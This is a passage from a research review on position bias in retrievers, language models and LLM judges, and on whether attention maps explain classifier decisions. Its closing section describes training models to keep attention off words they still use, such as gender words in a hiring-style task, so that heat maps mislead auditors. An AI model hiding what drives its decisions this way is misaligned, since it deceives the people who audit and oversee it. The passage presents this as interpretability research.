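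Released retrievers have the bias one would expect from such data. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where the answer began in a passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85 out of 100 when the answer began in the first 100 characters and 71 when it began after the first 500. BM25, which only matches keywords, scored 77 and 79. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues moved a sentence containing the answer through otherwise unhelpful text, and every retriever tested gave the text a lower score when the sentence came later. The effect was among the strongest in a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

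*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* found almost no position bias in rerankers, which process the question and the passage together. A retriever has to compress a passage into one vector before the question is available, so concentrating on the part that is usually important can help it. A judge also processes the question and both answers together, so results about retrievers may not apply to it.

If the bias arises because key facts come early in the training text, shuffling that text should remove it. Wu and Albreiki (2025) tested this in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* with Long-CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They confirmed that the beginning of a caption helps most in finding the right image. They then trained one version of the model on normal captions and another on captions with the sentences in random order. To test both versions, they divided each test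 caption into six segments, kept only the first segment, and moved it from the first position to the last. Retrieval accuracy fell from 58% to 28% with normal training and from 58% to 38% with shuffled training.

Shuffling thus removed about a third of the drop. The rest could come from the architecture or from CLIP's earlier training on ordinary captions, since Long-CLIP is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. The image encoder's bias is harder to attribute to the data, because the encoder usually did best when a segment was at the beginning or end of its input, even though the centre of an image was the most informative part.

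Wu and Albreiki also tested TULIP, a similar model with RoPE. When the first segment moved two places, accuracy fell from 66% to 6.5% in TULIP and from 58% to 49% in Long-CLIP, which uses learned absolute positions. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of RoPE.

### How wrong documents can teach a position bias

Language models often answer questions from a list of documents ranked by a search system. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that models trained on such lists can learn a position bias even if the right document is equally likely to appear at any position, because the most misleading wrong documents come first.

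They consider an ideal reader that has learned everything its training data reveal about position. Let r(j) be the probability that this reader gives to the document in place j being the right one. If the wrong documents are independent of each other,

log r(j) = log π(j) + log [F₁(xⱼ) / F₀ⱼ(xⱼ)] + constant

Here π(j) is how often the right document was in position j during training, F₁(xⱼ) is the probability that a right document looks like the one in position j, and F₀ⱼ(xⱼ) is the probability that a wrong document in position j looks like the one there.

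Suppose there are only two positions, and the right document is equally likely to be in either. The right document looks relevant 90% of the time. A wrong document looks relevant 50% of the time in the first position, but only 10% of the time in the second. The right document is therefore 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as a wrong one to look relevant in the first position, and 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely in the second. If both documents look relevant, the ideal reader considers the second five times as likely to be right, which is a recency bias. If wrong documents look relevant more often in the second position instead, the bias reverses. If the wrong documents are in random order and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere, position carries no information, so the ideal reader ignores it.

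Ma and colleagues tested these predictions by fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on lists of 20 documents. Putting the most misleading documents first shifted accuracy towards the end of the list, and reversing their order shifted it back. Placing the right document only in the second half produced the strongest shift towards the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the middle column averaged over places 5, 10 and 15:

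| Training | Right document first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.8 | 52.3 | 63.5 |
| Correct answers, search order | 53.3 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Correct answers, search order, attention training | 46.7 | 66.6 | 70.6 |
| Correct answers, random order | 62.2 | 65.2 | 65.3 |
| Exchangeable self-distillation | 58.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 |

In exchangeable self-distillation, a model first answers each question from the right document alone, then learns to give the same answer when that document is at a random place among 19 shuffled wrong ones. In the paper that introduced the method, it raised both average accuracy and accuracy at the worst position in all 12 comparisons with the original models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

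Vicuna-7B still strongly favoured the end after training on shuffled data, with accuracy of 58.4% in the first position and 73.9% in the last. Ma and colleagues traced part of this bias to RoPE by changing only the rotation between neighbouring tokens. At three quarters of the normal rotation, accuracy was 67.7% in both positions. The same change deepened the original model's U-shape, because it raised accuracy in the first position but not in the middle. Smaller rotations also made exact copying less reliable.

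The row with attention training is especially relevant to heat maps. It used the same search-ordered lists as the row above, but training also rewarded the model for attending to the right document. This reward left average accuracy over the five tested places at 63.4% and lowered accuracy when the right document came first. Attention to the right document rose three times as much as it did under self-distillation, but the answers were no better.

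The extra attention that early tokens receive under the causal mask was the same in every version, so it cannot explain why the versions had different position biases.

### When the data leave the choice open

After balanced training, Yu and colleagues' retrievers had little position bias, while Wu and colleagues' deeper networks still favoured the beginning. The tests differ in whether content can determine the answer. Yu and colleagues ask a model to find a document that answers a question, so relevant content can outweigh a slight preference for a position. Wu and colleagues present two identical items with conflicting labels, a conflict that never occurred in training because every class had one fixed label. The network can't use content to choose between the labels, so its architecture can determine the result.

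Salvatore and colleagues' free-recall task leaves a similar choice open, because the model can recall any word first. The architecture seems to matter most in such cases, while the data seem to matter most when they reward attention to a particular position.

*BayesJudge* illustrates that the same position bias matters more when the two answers are close in quality. Balanced training could therefore leave a judge that is reliable on clear cases but still favours one position in close ones. None of these studies trained judges, so this is a prediction.

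### The order of the training examples

These experiments vary where information appears within an example, not the order in which the model trains on the examples. Shuffling a collection of news articles changes when the model trains on each article, but every article still begins with its main facts. Coming first in training also doesn't put an example first in later prompts, so there is no obvious way for training order to create a preference for early tokens.

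The order of training examples could have an indirect effect if the examples at one stage of training put their answers early and those at another stage put them late. Yu and colleagues showed that a late stage of training can redirect tendencies from an earlier one, but they did this by changing the content of the late stage. None of the studies compared the same examples in different orders, so the studies provide no evidence that the order of training examples causes a bias towards early tokens.

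Ma and colleagues repeated their self-distillation training with three random seeds, which normally also changes the order of the examples. Accuracy stayed between 48.5% and 50.7% in the first position and between 62.6% and 65.3% in the last. These figures use a simpler scoring method than the one in the table. Random changes in the order of the examples, at least, seem to make little difference.

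## Behavioural tests of order sensitivity

A behavioural test changes the order of the input and records the output. It requires no access to a model's weights, so researchers can run it on closed commercial models, where outsiders cannot see the attention maps.

In the best-known test, *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and Liu and colleagues varied its position in the list. Accuracy was often highest when that passage came first or last. Changing its position could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%. The model scored 88.3% with only the right passage and 56.1% with no passages, and its lowest accuracy with 20 or 30 passages was below 56.1%.

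A second task used pairs of random identifiers, which have almost no meaning. The models received up to 300 pairs and had to return the partner of one identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the requested pair was in the worst position. The GPT model became perfect when the requested identifier appeared before the list as well as after it. This is consistent with causal masking, which lets tokens in the pairs attend to the request only if it precedes them. The same change hardly affected the U-shaped accuracy curve in the task with Wikipedia passages.

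The shape also varied within the Llama-2 family, whose models all have a causal mask. The model with 7 billion parameters favoured only the end of the list, but those with 13 and 70 billion parameters had a U-shape.

Recent models do much better on this kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the right document at each of five positions among 20 documents, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some gap between the best and worst of five positions is expected by chance, so the gaps for DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2 may not be position effects.

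Other tasks still produce large failures. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) hides a school mathematics problem in about 8,000 tokens of filler. With the problem in the middle, Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of 50 problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and a Qwen model 4%. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end only. Putting the second copy in the middle instead raised Kimi to 92% and MiMo to 70% but left Qwen at 4%. Kimi could therefore usually read a problem in the middle of the prompt, but it may not have recognised a single problem among the filler as the one it had to solve.

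### Swaps and rotations

Liu and colleagues' test measures whether a model finds an answer. When a model compares two options instead, the simplest test is to swap their order and ask again. If its verdict changes, the model chose the same position both times, either first or second.

Lech Mazur (2026) runs a benchmark that tests current judge models for order sensitivity. Each judge compares two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders, and may decline to choose. In the first results, from April 2026, the median model changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of the pairs on which it was decisive. GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate, 66%. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest, 20%, but it was decisive on only 55% of pairs. On average, the models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated a story 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale when it came first. Mistral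 Large 3 instead favoured the second story.

A flip rate and a first-pick rate measure different things. Consider one judge with both values above, a 45% flip rate and a 63% first-pick rate. Its verdict would be stable in 55% of pairs, and it would pick the story shown first in one of the two orderings of each, which contributes 27.5 points to the first-pick rate. To reach 63%, it would have to pick the story shown first in both orderings of another 35.5% of pairs. In the remaining 9.5%, it would pick the story shown second both times, so about a fifth of its flips would go against its general preference for the first position.

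Random variation probably does not explain most flips, because *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that judges gave highly consistent verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. Mazur's 45% flip rate comes from story pairs that are close in quality by design, so it probably does not apply when one answer is clearly better.

Testing every order of four options takes 24 prompts, and the number grows quickly as options are added. Rotating the four options takes only four prompts: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Each option then appears once in each position, but its neighbours mostly stay the same, so an effect of the preceding option can remain.

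Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show what such a test can hide if one looks only at the totals. Suppose a model picks the letter A in 40% of all prompts and B, C and D in 20% each. This can happen in two ways:

| Questions whose answer flips | Letters chosen on those questions | Total share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | always A | 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% |
| 60% | A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40% |

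A question with a stable answer adds equally to the totals for all four letters, because the chosen option appears once in each position. The unevenness of the totals therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among questions whose answers flip.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks, measuring how often a model's answer flips when the options are reordered and how unevenly the flipping answers are spread across the option letters. The flip rate falls as accuracy rises (a rank correlation of −0.95), and flips concentrate on questions where the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. The unevenness follows the model's general preference for certain letters. Dividing out that preference makes the flipping answers more even but leaves almost as many flips. Combining each order with its reverse removes about a third of the flips, partly because the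 model then settles on the same wrong option every time.

### Moving the right answer

Researchers can also put the right answer in the same place in every question and see how accuracy changes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did this with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

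| Model | Original places | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

llama-30B gains 15 points when every right answer is at A, but it knows no more than before. It simply chooses A more often than it should. The Falcon model has the opposite preference, and GPT-3.5-turbo favours the third place.

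Li and colleagues repeated the test on recent models. When the models had to answer directly, the largest gap between positions was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap to 1.5. They conclude that models trained to reason at length are nearly immune to position bias. Mazur's results limit that conclusion, because the GPT-5.4 that flipped most often was running at its "high" setting. Reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, but a judge comparing two versions of a story may have little basis for choosing between them.

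### Separating position from label

In all these exam questions, the first option is also labelled A, so a model that favours it may be responding to its position or to its letter. To separate the two effects, a test has to vary the letter independently of position, so that the first option is sometimes labelled A and sometimes B.

Suppose a judge sees many pairs of answers. Each answer appears in each place under each label, which takes four prompts per pair and cancels any preference for the content. The first-shown answer wins 70% of the time when its label is A and 54% when its label is B. If the effects of position and label simply add up, then

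50 + position + label = 70

50 + position − label = 54

Adding the equations gives 12 points for position, and subtracting them gives 8 points for the label A. A researcher using an ordinary swap, which always labels the first answer A, would see only the 70% and attribute all 20 points to position.

The calculation assumes that the two effects add together, but two measurements can't test this because they are only enough to determine the two unknowns. The judge might instead have no preference for the letter A, and being first might add 20 points in the familiar layout, A before B, but only 4 in the unfamiliar one. Repeating the test with neutral labels, or none, would help distinguish these explanations.

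Swapping the order of two options separates the effect of position from that of content. In a study of arbitrary choices across 21 model families, the company Crow Tech found that models chose the option listed first 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% after a swap. Position therefore added about 18 points to the 50% expected by chance, and the content of the option that originally came first added about 8. When a sentence of context preceded the question, the rates were 51.1% and 55.5%, so position added only about 3 points.

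Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model's bias in multiple-choice questions comes from the letters of the options or their positions. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that the options might be labelled B, D, A and C from top to bottom. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. They measured bias as the spread in accuracy across questions grouped by the letter of the right answer, or by its position when there were no letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the spread was 5.5 normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so most of this model's bias came from the letters.

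That result does not hold for every model. Without letters, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of two Llama-2 models grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. In those two models, a preference for certain letters may have been offsetting an opposite preference for certain positions. Removing the letters also changes the task. Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models by the probability of each option's full text, and accuracy usually fell.

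### Long lists

With two or four options, a preference for the first may matter only in close cases. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models between 5 and 160 options, and the preference for early options grew with the length of the list. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time and from the last fifth 1% of the time, although the right answers were spread evenly. Qwen3-30B chose from the first fifth 46% of the time.

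The options were numbered, so the models might have preferred low numbers rather than early positions. Lin and colleagues therefore reversed the numbering, giving the first option the highest number. The models still favoured the early options, which is good evidence that the order of the options affected their choices.

Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the right answer at different positions. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model stayed with the wrong option it had preferred before the insertion. Combining the model's choices over several shuffled orders raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points when there were 160 options.

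Every model tested became less accurate as the number of options grew. On 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 95.3% with 5 options to 62.2% with 160. On the medical task, GPT-5.4 dropped from 98.5% with 5 options to 49.0% with 640. To test whether longer prompts caused the drop, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without adding options. Llama's accuracy did not fall on HotpotQA, but it fell by up to 8.5 points on the medical task. This control is somewhat weak, because the added text repeats one bland paragraph that is easy to ignore, and at its longest it is only about half the length of 160 HotpotQA options, which take up about 14,400 tokens.

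### When the favoured position changes

A judge's preference for one position can also reverse when the options get worse. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and compared options of similar quality in every order. In both domains, the models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first colour at the top two levels and the second at the bottom two. The quality level at which the preference reversed differed between models and domains.

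The pattern was different with three options. At the second-lowest level, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour when run at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. At the second-highest level, Llama 3 8B split all its choices evenly between the first and last colours.

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that β, the first-answer preference in *BayesJudge*, depends on the quality of the answers and can change sign for the same judge. In a test that mixes good and poor answers, these opposite preferences could cancel out, so the average could be near zero even for a judge with a strong order effect on each kind.

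Such effects can hide a preference between the options, so they are not necessarily harmless tie-breaking. At temperature 0, all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour quality, as if they had no preference between the colours. Yin and colleagues give an example of how a model with a preference could produce the same pattern. Suppose it assigns option a a score of 5 and option b a score of 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It will always pick the first option, so averaging the two orders gives a tie, even though b has the higher score before the addition.

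At higher temperatures the model's choices vary, which can reveal the hidden preference. If the variation adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, the model picks option a 62.5% of the time when a is first and option b 87.5% of the time when b is first, so over both orders it picks b 62.5% of the time. In the experiment at temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour quality showed a significant preference of this kind. The order had therefore sometimes made the models choose the option they otherwise preferred less.

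In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) put a relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of a list in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese. The favoured position depended mainly on the model but also varied somewhat between languages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured late positions, which Menschikov and colleagues present as a challenge to the claim that transformers inherently prefer early tokens.

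Li and colleagues found even larger differences between languages in the size of the effect. When they moved the correct exam answer between positions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's varied by 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. Each model has the same mask, positional encoding and weights in every language.

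### From a first-option preference to attention

If the judge described at the beginning still prefers the first answer after all these controls, we still wouldn't know why, because several internal causes could produce the same choices.

Solved examples in a prompt can make a model favour some answer positions. Li and colleagues gave models five such examples before each exam question. When the models answered directly, the examples raised the gap between answer positions from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15.3 to 56.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples add their own bias, for instance because their correct letters are unevenly distributed. A model can also learn a convention in training, such as that search results come in order of relevance. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the passages that didn't contain the answer and telling the models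 that the order was random. The trends stayed the same, so that convention does not explain their U-shape.

Like the encoders among Yu and colleagues' retrievers, a model that chooses between options can be sensitive to order without a causal mask. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh (2026) tested Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads all the options in both directions and scores each one. Reordering the options changed its answer to 25.8% of 951 questions. Further training with the options in a fixed order reduced this to 11.4%, and further training with shuffled options reduced it to 7.2%. The figure was 0.5% with a layout that gives all options the same positions and stops them from attending to each other. In this model, the order effect depended on the positional encoding and on attention between options.

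Reversals with quality or language are hard to explain by a fixed pull towards early tokens, because such a pull would act in the same direction every time. Attention could still be a cause, since attention weights depend on content as well as position. For example, a model might attend more to the first of two good résumés but more to the second of two poor ones. Yin and colleagues distinguish the biases they study, which concern an option's place in a list of choices, from biases that arise from attention and positional encodings regardless of content.

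Lin and colleagues compared models' choices with their attention on HotpotQA with 80 options. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini attended considerably more to the later options, yet both models chose mostly early options. Predicting Phi-4-mini's choices from its attention map alone would have given the wrong direction. A few heads that favour early options could still drive the choice without showing up in such maps, and finding them would require interventions inside the model.

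## The debate over attention as explanation in text classifiers

In 2019, researchers began systematically testing how far attention maps can be trusted as explanations. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that the debate mostly concerned simple recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, not transformers.

The typical model was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads a text forwards and backwards and produces one hidden state per word. An attention layer averages these states, and a final layer turns the average into a decision, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text has one attention map instead of hundreds, and the decision depends on the text only through one weighted average, so attention weights should explain these decisions if they explain any. But as in a transformer's later layers, each state can contain information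 from the whole text, so the weight on a word's state is not necessarily a weight on the word itself.

### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs to classify text, answer questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The classifiers judged the sentiment of film reviews (SST and IMDB), sorted news and newsgroup posts by topic, detected drug reactions in tweets, and identified diabetes and types of anaemia from hospital records. The questions were about CNN articles and short artificial stories (bAbI). Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

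They used two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means that, ignoring ties, two rankings agree on which of two words matters more about 68% of the time. These are the average correlations with attention weights, with a range where the classes differ:

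| Data | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so its hidden states do not mix information from different words. Its much higher correlations suggest that this mixing is a large part of the problem in the BiLSTM.

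Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither the gradient nor leave-one-out is a ground truth, and that a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranks are mostly noise. But noise should also reduce the agreement between these two measures. On average, they agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2. SNLI was the only exception.

To test whether different weights lead to different predictions, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. In many texts the typical change in output was small, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched, text by text, for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured how far the weights differed with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,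 which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts they found adversarial weights with a divergence near that maximum.

In one negative review, the original attention map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial map highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. Records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. In these records, a few words indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves, and moving attention weight away from them did change the prediction.

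### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of films, products and businesses. Some models attended to words directly, while others attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. For the second kind, they tested only the sentence weights.

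Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it did not, the two weights were usually close in size. This is evidence that attention weights carry some information about importance. But for the recurrent models that attend to sentences, in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights, largest first, until the model's decision flipped. If the largest weights identify what the decision rests on, a few removals should be enough. In recurrent models that attend to all the words of a text, they often had to remove a large fraction of the weights. Removing weights in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer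 removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. The gradient order may not find the smallest set of weights that flips the decision either, but it shows that the attention order often misses a smaller set.

The encoder mattered here too. Decisions flipped sooner when each hidden state drew only on the two words on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

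### Why changing the weights can change so little

These tests can mislead when hidden states resemble each other. Suppose that two neighbouring words have hidden states of 1.0 and 0.95, where each number is the state's support for a positive verdict. The first receives 90% of the attention weight and the second 10%. If the weights are exchanged, 80% of the total weight moves, but the output hardly changes:

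0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955

The second state may be high only because the encoder copied information into it from the first word. In that case, deleting the first word could lower both states and reverse the classification, even though exchanging the weights does almost nothing. Setting the first weight to zero also fails to reveal the first word's influence, because the output is then 0.95. In the review with "waste" and "was", the state at "was" may likewise contain information from "waste". If so, the two maps are not competing explanations of the decision.

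Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found such redundancy in trained BiLSTMs. Because attention weights sum to 1, the classifier's score can be written as

score = Σᵢ αᵢ (w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the hidden state at word i, and w and b belong to the final layer. The term in brackets is the score the model would give if all the weight were on word i. In an example from SST, most words gave nearly the same prediction on their own as the whole text did.

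Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty for hidden states that differ from the vectors of their own words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the number of points lost when the attention weights are shuffled:

| Data | Ordinary model | Loss after shuffling | Model with penalty | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
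| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

The penalty made predictions depend much more on the weights, with little loss in performance. The small effect of shuffling in ordinary models therefore comes largely from their redundant hidden states. This weakens the inference from the shuffling test, but it doesn't make the original heat maps reliable. People read a heat map as showing which words mattered, and the weights cannot show which of two words mattered if their hidden states are interchangeable.

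### An explanation or the only explanation

The best-known reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the adversarial weights. They mainly argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second set of weights that fits the prediction does not make the first set false. They also object that no trained model produced the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, so for an IMDB review of average length (179 words), they could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output fixed.

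To test whether the models needed attention at all, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained BiLSTMs with the attention weights fixed at equal values. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They conclude that the last two, which include the data with the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, are poor test cases. That is a fair point about what attention can do when a model needs it, but a heat map from a news classifier can still mislead someone, who will rarely know whether the model needed its attention layer.

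They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without any adversary. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for records without diabetes, so very different adversarial weights are less surprising for those records.

To find a more realistic adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model on the whole dataset to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. On the diabetes task, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. On IMDB, however, an adversary with a divergence of 0.615 had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that attention is harder to manipulate than the text-by-text search suggested, which their diabetes results support better than their IMDB results do.

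Even a successful adversary is a different model, so its attention weights provide little evidence about whether the original model's weights explain the original model's decisions, however well they explain its own. Tutek and Šnajder add that an adversary trained to copy every prediction, including mistakes, may have to rely on similar patterns in the data. This would make different weights harder to find, so failing to find them is not strong evidence that the original weights explain the model's decisions either.

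In their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights to a small network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. These are the F1 scores with weights from four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
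| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In the transfer test, the original BiLSTM's weights worked best on three tasks and nearly best on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary and tend to fall on words that are useful for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A BiLSTM may have stored the gist of a review in its hidden state at the word "was", but a weight on that position is useless to a network that receives only the word itself. An adversary's weights could therefore fail the transfer test and still correctly indicate which hidden states the adversary used.

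### Which claims survive

The weak correlations hold up best against the criticism, but they need careful interpretation. Neely and colleagues, whom Lopardo and colleagues cite, argue that agreement between explanation methods is a sound test only if the correct explanation is known. The low correlation with gradients could then mean only that attention and gradients measure different things. The low correlation with leave-one-out is stronger evidence that attention weights were a poor guide to a word's influence in these BiLSTMs, because leave-one-out measures that influence directly.

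The finding that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction also still holds. It doesn't show that the original weights are wrong, because redundant hidden states would produce the same result. The title of Jain and Wallace's paper is broader than their evidence, since attention behaved much as one would hope with a simple encoder and for one diagnosis. Their advice not to present highlighted words as the ones responsible for a prediction holds up well for recurrent models.

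### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection that no model produces the alternative weights. They trained models to keep attention away from certain words by adding a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention weight on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the forbidden words were those that reveal gender. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender a useful clue. In a second task, the label was simply the gender of the pronouns. In a third, a film review was followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was forbidden. These are the results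 for BiLSTMs, with λ = 0.1 for the manipulated models:

| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary model: accuracy | Weight on forbidden words | Manipulated model: accuracy | Weight on forbidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | below 0.000001% |
| Sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

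In the first two tasks, the manipulated model needed the forbidden words to be so accurate, yet its attention map gives them almost no weight. The sentiment model lost much of its accuracy, perhaps because it was too small to classify the review while keeping attention off it. On the same task, BERT's accuracy stayed at about 91% while its average attention weight on the review fell from 59% to less than 0.01%.

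To find out how the information still reached the output, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still identified the gender correctly in over 99% of cases, because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring states. A model without an encoder could not copy it, and its accuracy dropped to about 50%. That model had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. Its weight on them had fallen from 99.2% to 3.4%, so a vector about 29 times as long would contribute as much as before. An attention sink has the reverse combination, a large weight on a short vector, so its weight is also a misleading measure of its contribution.

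The manipulation reduces performance more when a model depends heavily on attention. In English-to-German translation, reducing the attention weight on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. Bastings and Filippova cite an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that attention should not be judged by single-text classification, because it matters much more in tasks with two texts, such as translation.

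The experiment shows that a model can use a word even when its attention weight is low, so an auditor cannot rely on low weights to establish that a hiring model ignores gender. It does not show that ordinary models' attention maps are misleading, because ordinary models are trained without this penalty.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and a choice of tools

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation models. With the ordinary maps, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. The figure fell to 0% with both the manipulated maps and maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's. The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary maps scored 3.00, the manipulated maps 2.67 and the adversary's maps 1.00. The adversary usually put nearly all its weight on one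 uninformative word, while the manipulated model still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

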